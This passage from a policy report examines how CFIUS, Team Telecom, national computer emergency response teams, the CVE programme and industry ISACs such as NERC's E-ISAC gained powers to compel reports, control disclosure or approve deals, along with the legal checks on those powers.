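The time limits are less strict than they look. Companies still negotiating when time runs short can ask to withdraw their notice and file a new one, which restarts the clock. The committee has to approve the withdrawal, but both sides usually want more time. Chinese buyers filed 33 notices in 2025, more than buyers from any other country, but China was not among the top three when the committee counted each deal once, which suggests that many of the 33 were repeat filings. The clock also stops when Congress fails to fund the government, and funding lapses paused cases filed in 2025 for more than 120 days in total.

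| Notices filed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 207 |
| Went on to an investigation | 114 |
| Withdrawn | 61 |
| Withdrawn and filed again | 51 |
| Withdrawn and the deal abandoned | 10 |
| Cleared with mitigation agreements or orders | 15 |
| Prohibited by the president | 2 |

Seven of the ten abandoned deals ended because the committee saw no way to remove the risk or because the companies rejected its terms. The other three ended for commercial reasons. Presidents have issued only eleven prohibitions since 1988, nine of them on notices filed since 2016, so the number of prohibitions greatly understates the committee's power. The committee cannot prohibit a deal itself, but companies that expect the president to follow its advice have little reason to wait for his decision.

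Mitigation can reach far into a company. The committee's conditions in 2025 included keeping certain facilities in the United States, getting approval before foreign nationals visited, and appointing a director or security officer acceptable to the government. A buyer can also hand its voting rights to American proxies, so that it owns the business but does not run it. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) compares the committee to a regulator that can redesign a company's ownership and management. It reports 40 site visits to check compliance in 2025, down from 79 the year before, and attributes the drop to the funding lapses.

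### Why it is risky not to file

Most foreign investors can still decline to file. In 2025 the committee identified thousands of potential deals that nobody had reported to it, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Most buyers of, say, a hotel chain face little risk if they don't file.

The risk is not small for a Chinese buyer of semiconductor technology, and it lasts because the committee's power to call in a deal never expires, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). In April 2024 HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, bought the chip business of Emcore, in New Jersey, for $2.92 million, a price reported in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Blocks HieFo Chip Deal With Emcore, Citing Security* (2026). HieFo notified the committee only after the committee's staff had found the deal, according to a Treasury statement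 described in ArentFox Schiff's *CFIUS Strikes Again*. On 2 January 2026 President Trump gave HieFo 180 days to sell everything it had bought. The White House's order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, also required HieFo to certify its compliance every week, open its premises to inspectors and let the committee object to any new buyer.

Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter Systems in 2020, and five years later Trump ordered it to sell. Suirui did not comply, and the Justice Department sued. Owners in this position may have put years of work into a business that they must now sell to a buyer who knows the sale is forced. Filing with CFIUS is therefore, in practice, an approval step for some investors and a formality that others can skip, depending mostly on who the buyer is and what it is buying.

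### What the courts will and will not review

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four companies that were developing wind farms near a Navy installation in Oregon. It did not seek clearance first. The committee ordered Ralls to stop construction, and in September 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell the four companies. Ralls sued.

The trial court dismissed the case, but in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014) the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government had taken Ralls' property without due process of law. Before the president decides, the government must tell the company what it intends to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The court also held that Ralls had not given up these rights by skipping the voluntary filing beforehand, though an investor that skips it can still lose its business.

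The ruling did not let courts review the president's finding that a deal threatens national security. The statute bars such review, and the judges also treated the finding as a political matter outside their role. The government may also withhold classified evidence, as Morgan Lewis noted, and that may be the evidence that matters in a security case. A president can therefore hear a company out, reject its reply and make the same order again. A federal district court has since rejected due process claims by Suirui's parent company and issued a preliminary injunction to move the sale of Jupiter along. Kirkland & Ellis advises clients that the practical remedy for a bad outcome is to negotiate with the committee, not to sue.

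### Nippon Steel and the golden share

If companies have to negotiate, it matters what the government can ask for. The purchase of U.S. Steel by Japan's Nippon Steel is the best test so far.

Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel filed a voluntary notice with CFIUS in March 2024. The committee referred the deal to President Biden that December with a split recommendation, and he blocked it on 3 January 2025. President Trump then had the committee review it again. According to *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025), no president had reopened a closed review before. In June 2025 Trump allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, and the deal closed five days later.

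The agreement came with a "golden share", which carries special rights over the company's decisions. The government can appoint one independent director. U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to cut its promised investment, to move production or jobs abroad, or to buy certain competitors in the United States. S&P Global also lists rights over closing or idling U.S. Steel's American plants and over the company's name and headquarters. PublicSource reported from company filings that Trump or someone he chooses holds these rights while he is president, and that they go to the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president.

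The government has a case for this, because the committee must consider domestic production for national defense, and a country that cannot make steel will struggle to build warships. But consent over jobs, sourcing and plant closures looks very much like the "essential commerce" that Congress removed from the Exon-Florio amendment in 1988. The statute allows conditions that reduce a security risk arising from the deal itself, and an American owner could have closed the same plants without the government's consent.

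A court is unlikely to decide whether the golden share went too far. Nippon Steel wanted the purchase and accepted the terms, so it has little reason to sue. Fortune (2025) reported that the companies did not release the agreement, so few outsiders can compare its conditions with the risk they are supposed to address.

### Team Telecom

Another review body developed with much less help from Congress. A foreign-owned phone company that wants to carry calls between the United States and other countries needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). From the 1990s the FCC asked security and law enforcement officials for their views on these applications, and generally deferred to them. The officials came from the Justice, Defense and later Homeland Security departments, and became known as Team Telecom. No statute set up the group, and it had no deadlines. China Mobile, a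 Chinese state-owned company, applied for a licence in 2011, but the executive branch did not recommend refusal until 2018, and the FCC refused the application in 2019.

In April 2020 Trump formalized the group with Executive Order 13913. The attorney general chairs it, and it has 120 days for an initial review and 90 more for a second assessment if it needs one. It can recommend that the FCC refuse a licence, attach conditions or revoke an existing one, but the FCC still makes the formal decision. The order gave applicants their first timetable, but it also made permanent a power the group had gained because the FCC habitually waited for its answer.

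### Did Congress choose this?

The main defence of CFIUS is that elected lawmakers gave it its powers in public, and this is true of most of them. Congress debated Exon-Florio closely enough for one phrase to help bring down a trade bill. In 2007 and 2018 Congress reviewed the committee's membership, procedure, jurisdiction and reporting together, so the resulting acts ratified much of its earlier growth. The Byrd amendment is a weaker example, because it was one provision in a large defence bill.

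The committee's members did not push for most of this either. Critics in Congress complained in 1980 that the committee was not doing its job, in 1989 that it had never found a deal that needed federal intervention, and in 1992 that it was too timid. The Dubai dispute was about a deal the committee had cleared. The expansion came more from pressure by Congress than from mission creep.

The other defence is that threats changed. Tarbert argues that China's rise, more complicated deals and new technology had opened gaps in the older law. He has a point about the small stakes, which an investor could use to get technical information without controlling a company. But the powers stay in place when Congress starts worrying about a different country. Exon-Florio was largely a response to Japanese buyers, and in 2025 Japanese investors filed more declarations than those of any other country. Outsiders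 also have difficulty checking how serious the present threat is. Congress requires the committee to report each year on whether any country has a coordinated strategy to acquire critical American technology, and in the latest public report the committee wrote only that the answer is classified.

Neither defence covers the steps officials took between statutes. The administration obtained the power to reopen cleared deals first from Alcatel, and Congress approved it later. Congress last rewrote the committee's powers as a whole in 2018, seven years before a president acquired a say over where U.S. Steel makes its steel.

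## Computer emergency response teams: from voluntary help to compulsory reports

DARPA founded the CERT Coordination Center after the Morris worm of 1988, and the center still has no power to give orders. National governments later set up their own response teams, some of which can require companies to report incidents within hours and seek penalties if they don't. In China, officials also control when researchers may publish the security flaws they find.

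### How CERT/CC handles a flaw

At first the center, now called CERT/CC, generally kept a flaw secret until the vendor had a fix, so a slow vendor could leave its customers exposed indefinitely. On 3 October 2000 the center announced a new policy on Bugtraq, a mailing list whose members often published flaws without waiting for anyone. The center would now disclose flaws 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the vendor had a fix (CERT/CC, 2000).

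Suppose a student discovers that a home router accepts a hidden password and reports it to CERT/CC. The staff check the report and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they are short of time, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. If they take the case, they contact the manufacturer privately and plan to publish a notice 45 days after their first attempt to reach it, even if it never replies.

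CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets staff publish a flaw sooner than scheduled if attackers are already using it, or later if the repair means changing an industry standard. Staff also negotiate with vendors that ask for more time. Government Technology reported in 2000 that CERT/CC staff do not publish exploits, the working code that shows how to carry out an attack.

The manufacturer can legally ignore CERT/CC. But once the notice is published, both customers and attackers know about the hidden password, and the customers have no fix for it. A delay that had harmed only the customers, without their knowledge, now also harms the manufacturer, which has to explain itself to them. A manufacturer that needs another month must ask CERT/CC, which can refuse.

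This is a mild form of gatekeeping power. CERT/CC decides when to publish a flaw, but it cannot take the router off the market. Its power over vendors also depends on the people who find flaws. If the student thinks CERT/CC is too lenient with manufacturers, she can publish the flaw herself. Vendors can fairly complain that 45 days is short for a flaw in a medical device that needs new safety tests, and that publication helps attackers in the meantime. The policy leaves that judgment to CERT/CC's staff, and a vendor that disagrees has no one to appeal to.

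People often confuse three powers that a response team might have: compelling companies to report to it, controlling publication by deciding who else finds out and when, and approving products for sale. CERT/CC has some control over publication but neither of the other two powers. National teams have mostly gained the power to compel reports.

### The United States: directives, a catalogue and a reporting law

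The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened its own response team, US-CERT, in 2003, with CERT/CC as a partner. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within the department in 2018, now does that work.

CISA's clearest power is over other parts of the government. Since 2014 the Secretary of Homeland Security has been able to issue "binding operational directives", which federal agencies must by law follow, although military and intelligence systems are largely exempt. In 2021 CISA used a directive to start the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have used. Agencies had to fix each flaw by a set date, usually within two weeks for new ones.

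In June, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced that timetable with deadlines that depend on whether the machine can be reached from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attack would give total or partial control of the machine. In the worst case on all four, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether intruders have already used it. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt these deadlines, which the law firm Wiley Rein called "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

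An agency that misses a deadline faces little more than embarrassment. The 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that were late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. A separate directive on cloud security gave agencies until June 2025 to adopt a list of settings, and 88 of 102 agencies failed to adopt them all. In February 2026, 78 still had not, according to an audit by the department's inspector general reported in Starks (2026), *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*. An agency counted as failing if it skipped even one setting, but the missing settings included basic ones, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. The inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies comply in full and on time.

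The directives may bind some private companies more tightly than the agencies they address, because a contractor could lose its contract over a deadline that an agency can miss for months. The directives do not apply to contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts so that contractors can help them comply. Wiley Rein expects the new terms to appear in future contracts and possibly in FedRAMP, the programme through which cloud companies qualify to serve the government. CISA also "strongly encourages" everyone else to comply, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

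CISA has had much less power to find out about attacks on private companies, which mostly chose what to tell it. Congress grew impatient with this after two attacks. In 2020 investigators found that Russian spies had hidden code in updates from SolarWinds, whose software many federal agencies used, and in 2021 criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast, to shut down. President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) on 15 March 2022. The act will require companies in sectors such as energy, health care and finance to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

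Congress tried to keep some of the trust that voluntary reporting depends on. Regulators may not punish a company on the basis of its report alone, and the public cannot obtain the report through a freedom of information request. If a company does not report, CISA can issue a subpoena and pass the information it obtains to regulators and prosecutors, which gives companies a reason to report before they are subpoenaed.

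None of this yet applies to companies, because CISA has to write a rule first. It published a proposal in April 2024, estimating that the rule would cover more than 316,000 organisations. Many of them objected that the scope was too wide and that they already reported to other regulators. The second objection had merit, since GAO found that 80 of 117 federal cyber reporting rules overlapped, according to CyberScoop's *CIRCIA*. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and held another round of public meetings in June 2026. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) read the meetings as a sign of changes to come. CISA sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. On 10 November the review was still pending and the text was not public, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate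 Waits*.

Congress imposed the reporting duty deliberately, so it is not an example of mission creep. The act passed as part of a large spending bill, but its whole subject was whether reporting should become compulsory, and the Senate had already approved a similar measure separately. Congress also required CISA to consult the public before the duty could take effect, which is one reason the process has taken more than four years.

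### India: six hours to report

India's national team, CERT-In, began work in 2004. In 2008 Parliament amended the Information Technology Act to make the team the national agency for cyber incidents, with power to ask companies for information and give them directions. On 28 April 2022 CERT-In used that power to issue general rules for service providers, data centres, companies and government bodies.

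Organisations must report an incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it or hearing of it from someone else. The 20 types of reportable incident include break-ins to social media accounts and scanning of critical systems, which is often only a check for ways in. Organisations must also keep their system logs for 180 days and hand them over when CERT-In asks. Anyone who fails to comply risks a fine or up to a year in prison.

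Six hours after its screens go dark, a hospital may not yet know whether the cause was an attack or a power fault, so it must either send a report with almost nothing in it or break the rule. CERT-In gets an early warning if many hospitals report at once, but it also has to sort through many false alarms.

Providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and traffic, had a different complaint. The directions required them to record customers' names, addresses and reasons for using the service and to keep the records for five years. Several advertise that they keep no such records. The minister in charge said companies unwilling to follow the rules were free to leave, and ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India.

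The Indian case is closer to mission creep than the American law. Parliament gave CERT-In a broad power in 2008, when its job was mainly to collect and share information about attacks. Fourteen years later, officials used that power to impose duties on nearly every organisation in the country. These included record-keeping by VPN companies, which has as much to do with policing as with repairing computers. Critics objected that the public had no chance to comment first. The government's best answer is that Parliament had expressly authorised directions and penalties, so CERT-In did not invent its authority.

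CERT-In also has a less visible source of power in its list of approved security auditors. Firms can sell security audits in India without being on the list, but they lose much of the best-paid work. Government websites need an audit from a listed firm before they go online, the central bank requires payment companies to use listed firms, and the securities regulator requires the same of stockbrokers. The listing is therefore a de facto approval for auditors, mainly because other regulators require it.

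Outsiders have trouble checking how CERT-In uses these powers. In November 2023 the government exempted it from most of the Right to Information Act, under which Indians can request official records.

### China: reporting to the ministry before the public

China's rules on flaws in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued them jointly with the police ministry and the internet regulator. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry's platform within two days, and the ministry passes the report to the national response team and the police. The duty covers every flaw, including those no attacker has used yet.

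The rules also bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the vendor has a fix, unless they have first discussed it with the vendor and reported to the industry and police ministries. Researchers may not publish attack tools, or share an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. During major national events, they need the police ministry's consent to publish anything about a flaw.

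These rules partly resemble CERT/CC's own practice of telling the vendor first and not publishing exploits. The largest difference is that CERT/CC publishes after 45 days even if the vendor refuses to act, while in China the researcher must persuade officials. The vendor has therefore lost its main reason to hurry, and the officials know about the flaw while everyone else remains exposed to it. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), found that the ministry's reports also reached the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, which could use the flaws to break into foreign systems.

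Three months after the rules took effect, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, China's largest cloud company, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component for recording what software is doing. Log4j was running inside a vast number of products worldwide, and the flaw let an attacker take over a machine by getting it to log a short line of text. The researcher reported it privately on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. The flaw became public around 9 December, and the ministry said that it, too, learned of the flaw then.

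Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about threats because the company had not reported the flaw promptly. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was.

The researcher had followed the norms of coordinated disclosure. It is not clear that Alibaba Cloud broke the two-day rule, which binds companies that provide the product, while other finders are only encouraged to report. The ministry did not have to decide whether the company had broken it, because it withdrew a privilege and imposed no fine. Any Chinese security company that valued its standing with the ministry could see that it was wiser to report to officials at once, whatever the rules required.

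### The European Union: when a team may hold back a report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers almost anything with software in it, from baby monitors to operating systems. Most of its duties begin in December 2027, but the reporting duties started on 11 September 2026, 21 months after the act came into force, on a timetable that HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* also describes. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must do the following:

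1. Send an early warning within 24 hours.
2. Send a fuller notice within 72 hours.
3. Send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround.

For severe security incidents that affect a product, the manufacturer takes the same first two steps, then files a final report a month after the fuller notice. It files everything on one platform, which delivers it to a designated national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. If it does not, the response team may tell them.

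In October 2023, during negotiations over the act, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that governments would hold a collection of unpatched flaws that spies could misuse or hackers could steal. The final act keeps the 24-hour deadline but applies it only to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so the collection should be far smaller than China's.

The team that first receives a report must normally pass it without delay to the teams in other EU countries where the product is on sale. It may hold the report back for as long as strictly necessary if there are good security reasons, for instance because the manufacturer is still working on a fix under coordinated disclosure. It must tell ENISA why it is holding the report back and when it expects to share it.

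In rarer cases ENISA does not get the full report either. The manufacturer has to state that attackers have used the flaw only in that team's country, that sharing it would harm the country's essential interests, or that spreading the details would create an immediate high risk. ENISA then learns only that a report exists, what kind of product and attack it concerns, and that the manufacturer has cited security grounds. If ENISA suspects a danger to the whole EU market, it can recommend that the team share the full report.

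So a national team has some control over who learns of a flaw, and it must explain its use of that control to another official body. Users and researchers get no explanation, since the reason for secrecy could reveal the flaw. ENISA's check is also weakest in cases involving a country's own interests, where a government might be most tempted to keep a flaw for its spies.

### The CVE system: who decides what counts as a flaw

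Response teams need a common way to refer to a flaw. Since 1999 MITRE, a non-profit research corporation, has run the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each flaw a number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for the Log4j flaw. More than 400 organisations, most of them software companies, volunteer as numbering authorities and assign most of the numbers, each usually for its own products.

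A software company therefore often makes the first decision on whether a fault in its own product is a security flaw. A finder who disagrees can appeal to a more senior authority within the programme. The programme can also wrongly list an ordinary bug as a security flaw. In 2023 somebody obtained a number for an old bug in curl, a free tool for transferring data, and a US government database initially scored its severity at 9.8 out of 10. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said that it was not a security problem at all. The programme marked the entry as disputed but would not withdraw it. The curl project became a numbering authority the following year so that it would make the first decision in future cases.

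CISA built its catalogue on this system and lists only flaws that have CVE numbers. A volunteer who decides that a fault is not a flaw can therefore also keep it from triggering a federal deadline. Nobody appears to have planned for volunteers to have that influence. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms for gradual change, CISA layered a legal duty on top of a voluntary numbering scheme.

The programme also depends on the US government for funding, which CISA provides. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire and that no new flaws would enter the list after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA extended the contract by 11 months the night before the deadline, according to HSToday's *CISA Extends CVE Program Contract With MITRE for 11 Months, Avoiding Disruption*. In those few days, members of the programme's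 board announced a foundation that could take over the programme, and the next month the EU launched its own vulnerability database.

The immediate danger to the CVE programme has passed. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and the programme now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget, according to *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (CSO Online, 2026). But CISA's role is growing along with its commitment. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June a plan to write that role into the annual defense bill. In September CISA published a plan to improve the programme's data as the number of flaws surges. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the measurements that would show whether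 the data was improving.

### Reports, publication and approval

A duty to report works differently from a licence, though it can feel like one to a company that has to meet it. A manufacturer that reports a flaw in Germany can keep selling the product while the response team reads the report. Only one column of the table below concerns permission to sell, and the response teams have almost no power over that permission.

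| Body | Compelling reports | Controlling publication | Approving products |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | None | Sets the date for flaws it handles | None |
| CISA | Federal agencies now; critical infrastructure companies once the rule takes effect | Can set dates for flaws it coordinates | None, though DHS directives can make agencies remove a product |
| CERT-In | Almost all organisations, within 6 hours | Coordinates disclosure with vendors | None, though it lists approved auditors |
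| China's industry ministry | Makers of network products, within 2 days | Restricts it by law, with the police ministry | None under the 2021 rules |
| EU response teams | Manufacturers, within 24 hours | Can delay sharing with other teams and can warn users | None; separate market authorities can order products off sale |

In the American case, a directive came close to a ban. In September 2017, before CISA existed, DHS ordered civilian agencies to find and remove antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, fearing the Russian government could use it to get into federal computers. The department invited Kaspersky to reply in writing, considered the reply and kept the order. That December, Congress wrote a similar ban into law.

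Kaspersky sued over both. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld the statute and declined to rule on the directive, because cancelling it would not have helped the company while the statute stood. Other customers could still buy the software until 2024, when the Commerce Department banned new sales nationwide under a separate power over foreign technology.

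## Information sharing and analysis centers: when membership stops being optional

An ISAC can usually do little more to a company that stays silent than stop sending it warnings, whereas a response team backed by a reporting law can seek penalties. But American regulators have sometimes rewarded companies for ISAC membership, and the electricity industry's ISAC is part of an organisation that can fine the same utilities the ISAC asks for help.

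### How a warning travels

Suppose a credit union in Ohio gets an emailed invoice that installs spyware on any computer that opens it. A security officer there uploads the sender's address and the file's digital fingerprint to the banks' ISAC. The ISAC's analysts look for similar reports, remove anything that would identify the credit union, and send an alert to the other members. A bank in Texas can then block the file before anyone there receives it.

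Each alert carries a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, a labelling scheme that response teams use worldwide. A red alert is only for the individuals who receive it. Amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need to know, green lets them share it with others in the same field, and clear means anyone may publish it. The colours have no legal force of their own, so an ISAC relies on its membership terms to enforce them. Its strongest sanction is to expel a member that leaks. Expulsion would hurt a small member more than a large bank, which could replace much of what it lost by buying warnings from commercial security firms.

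### The 2015 law that protects companies when they share

Before 2015, a cautious lawyer could give a company several reasons not to take part in information sharing. Competitors who swapped information could be accused of collusion, customers could sue over the monitoring that detected an attack, and a regulator could use the company's own report against it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 dealt with most of these worries. It exempts the sharing of threat information from antitrust law, protects companies from liability if they follow its terms, and leaves them free not to share or act on what they receive (Mayer Brown, 2025). Companies keep their legal privilege over what they share, and governments face limits on using it for regulatory enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025). In return, a company must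 make reasonable efforts to remove personal information that the warning does not need. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2025) lists the ISACs among the channels through which companies can share. The act requires only federal agencies to share, and they must pass warnings to companies promptly, according to Lawfare.

Despite the limit on enforcement, agencies may use what companies share when they write new rules on computer security. A company can report a break-in without handing over evidence against itself, but an industry that reports many break-ins may help its regulator make the case for stricter rules.

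Congress set the act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. It lapsed for six weeks until Congress revived it on 12 November, through 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). It lapsed again for a few days before a funding bill renewed it until 30 September 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that a further stopgap extended it to 11 December 2026.

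The act has support in both parties and in the White House, but it most needs the support of Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will back a long renewal only if it comes with a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). His complaint resembles the publishers' complaint against Rhode Island's commission, but it is about the cybersecurity agency CISA, not the act, which has the same initials. The House's version of the annual defence bill would renew the act for ten years and the Senate's would not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to adopt the House's version, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

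Companies seem to have kept sharing anyway. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange warnings, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have put off companies that had not yet started. This is one well-placed person's impression, not a count of reports. If he is right, the protection matters most when a company's lawyers are deciding whether to join, and less once its engineers routinely share warnings.

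### When regulators recommend joining

Banks were the first to face pressure to join. In November 2014 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which American bank regulators agree on how to inspect banks, recommended that banks of all sizes take part in the financial ISAC. Banks could legally stay out, but the same regulators examine them, and an examiner may ask how a bank learns of new threats. A bank that hasn't joined can't cite membership and needs another answer.

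The pressure on banks to join the financial ISAC was mild. In 2015 the FFIEC published a tool for banks to rate their own security. Its lowest level called for a source of threat information, such as the ISAC or US-CERT, the government's response team. US-CERT's alerts were free, so a small bank could reach that level without paying a membership fee. The FFIEC retired the tool in August 2025 and pointed banks to general guides such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. That framework calls for organisations to get threat intelligence from sharing forums but doesn't specify which ones, so banks that use it have more choice about where to get warnings.

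The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offered medical device makers something more valuable. A maker that alters a device already in use to reduce a health risk must normally report the change to the FDA within ten working days, and the FDA may then list it publicly as a recall. In guidance issued in December 2016, the FDA said that it did not intend to enforce this duty for a security flaw if the maker did all of the following:

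- It knew of no deaths or serious injuries from the flaw.
- It told its customers about the flaw and planned a fix within 30 days.
- It delivered the fix within 60 days.
- It took an active part in an organisation that shares information about flaws in medical devices, and gave that organisation what it told its customers.

A company whose insulin pump accepts commands from any radio within range can skip reporting the flaw to the FDA if it belongs to a sharing organisation and fixes the pump within 60 days. A competitor that fixes an identical flaw just as fast but doesn't belong to one must file a report. Membership has become a condition of the exemption, so a sharing organisation that expelled a manufacturer would also make it ineligible.

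The FDA had a sensible reason for its offer, since a maker that shares details of a flaw may help others find it in their own products. It also let makers choose among sharing organisations, so none had a monopoly on the benefit. Congress later added a much firmer rule and left the offer in place. Since March 2023, a maker applying to sell a new connected device has had to submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the sale, including coordinated disclosure. The law gives the FDA another ground for keeping a device off the market, but it does not require anyone to join an ISAC.

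### How the electricity industry's council became its enforcer

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began with no authority over utilities. A blackout in November 1965 cut off electricity to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario, and Congress considered giving federal regulators more authority over the grid. In 1968 the utilities instead formed their own council, which wrote operating rules that they promised to follow.

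NERC's rules depended on goodwill between companies that did not compete. By the late 1990s, governments had opened power markets and many of these companies did compete, so one that spent money on the reliability of the shared grid could lose business to one that didn't. NERC began asking Congress to make its rules enforceable.

Congress acted only after a worse blackout. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while a failed alarm system kept the operators from noticing, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A task force from the two governments found that companies had violated several of NERC's rules, but nobody could fine them for it. The task force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties for violations.

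In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates power sales between states, to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in July 2006. The first standards became mandatory on 18 June 2007, and FERC approved the first cybersecurity standards in January 2008, according to Robb (2019), who testified to Congress as NERC's chief executive. Under the Act, FERC must approve each standard, and a company that is fined can appeal to FERC.

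NERC had run the electricity industry's ISAC, now called the E-ISAC, since 1999, according to its testimony to Congress. Reporting to the centre became more worrying without any new rules there, because after June 2007 a utility that disclosed a weakness was telling part of an organisation that could fine it for having one. Mahoney and Thelen would call this drift, since the centre's work stayed the same while the organisation around it changed. President Clinton's 1998 directive had suggested modelling ISACs on an agency that was neither a regulator nor a police force, and the E-ISAC no longer fitted that description.

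### The wall inside NERC

Suppose intruders reach a utility's control centre through a server that lacks a security fix released three months earlier. Other utilities may run the same server, so this is the detail they most need. It may also be evidence of a violation, because NERC's standards require utilities to check for new fixes at least every 35 days and then install them or plan some other protection.

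In a filing connected with a five-year review of its performance, NERC explained that companies might hesitate to share information if they feared that the E-ISAC would refer it to NERC's enforcement programme, and that it needed a policy to keep the centre and the programme separate. NERC's *Board of Trustees Agenda* (2012) lists a policy statement on the centre for approval in February 2012, more than four years after the first standards became mandatory.

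E-ISAC staff may see what members send in, but the rules bar them from telling enforcement staff about possible violations, and bar enforcement staff from going to the E-ISAC to look for them. The two groups have separate computer networks, a NERC spokesperson told Utility Dive in 2023. *Grid monitor gambles on more utility information-sharing* (Sobczak, 2018) describes badge-locked doors between them. Tom Alrich, a security consultant, said that NERC had built "a literal wall" through its Washington office.

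A utility's reports to the E-ISAC are kept from NERC's enforcement staff, but NERC's auditors can still find a violation, such as an unpatched server, on their own visit and fine the utility for it. This is a reasonable compromise, since otherwise a utility could escape any penalty by reporting the violation to the E-ISAC first.

It also makes a breach of the rules hard to detect. If somebody at the E-ISAC tipped off an auditor, the auditor could "discover" the server during a routine inspection, and the utility would struggle to prove what had happened. The ban on passing information along is part of a code of conduct, so NERC, as the employer, is responsible for enforcing it. The same chief executive and board oversee both sides of the wall. NERC's spokesperson said the process had worked "effectively and without fail", which may well be true, but NERC was judging its own staff.

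CSC 2.0 (2023), a volunteer successor to a cybersecurity policy commission set up by Congress, learned from interviews that utilities' in-house lawyers still sometimes advised them to keep certain information from the E-ISAC. The interviews do not show how often this happened. Alrich thought the worry was overblown. An executive at the Salt River Project, a large Arizona utility, told Sobczak in 2018 that he had no trust issues himself but thought other utilities would feel more comfortable once they understood the separation.

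One remedy is to move the E-ISAC out of NERC. Patrick Miller, a consultant who complained to Sobczak that utilities volunteered very little, suggested copying aviation, where pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA rather than the agency that can take away their licences. But CSC 2.0 pointed out that the E-ISAC would probably lose its main funding and many of its relationships with utilities. NERC's money lets the E-ISAC admit members free, whereas most other ISACs charge. An executive at a cybersecurity company proposed CISA as the new host. That looks less attractive now that CISA is sending out fewer alerts, which Daniel blames on cuts to its staff and money. Whoever sets up an ISAC for AI developers will have to make a similar choice between a host with money and one that its members do not fear.

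### Compulsory reports to a voluntary centre

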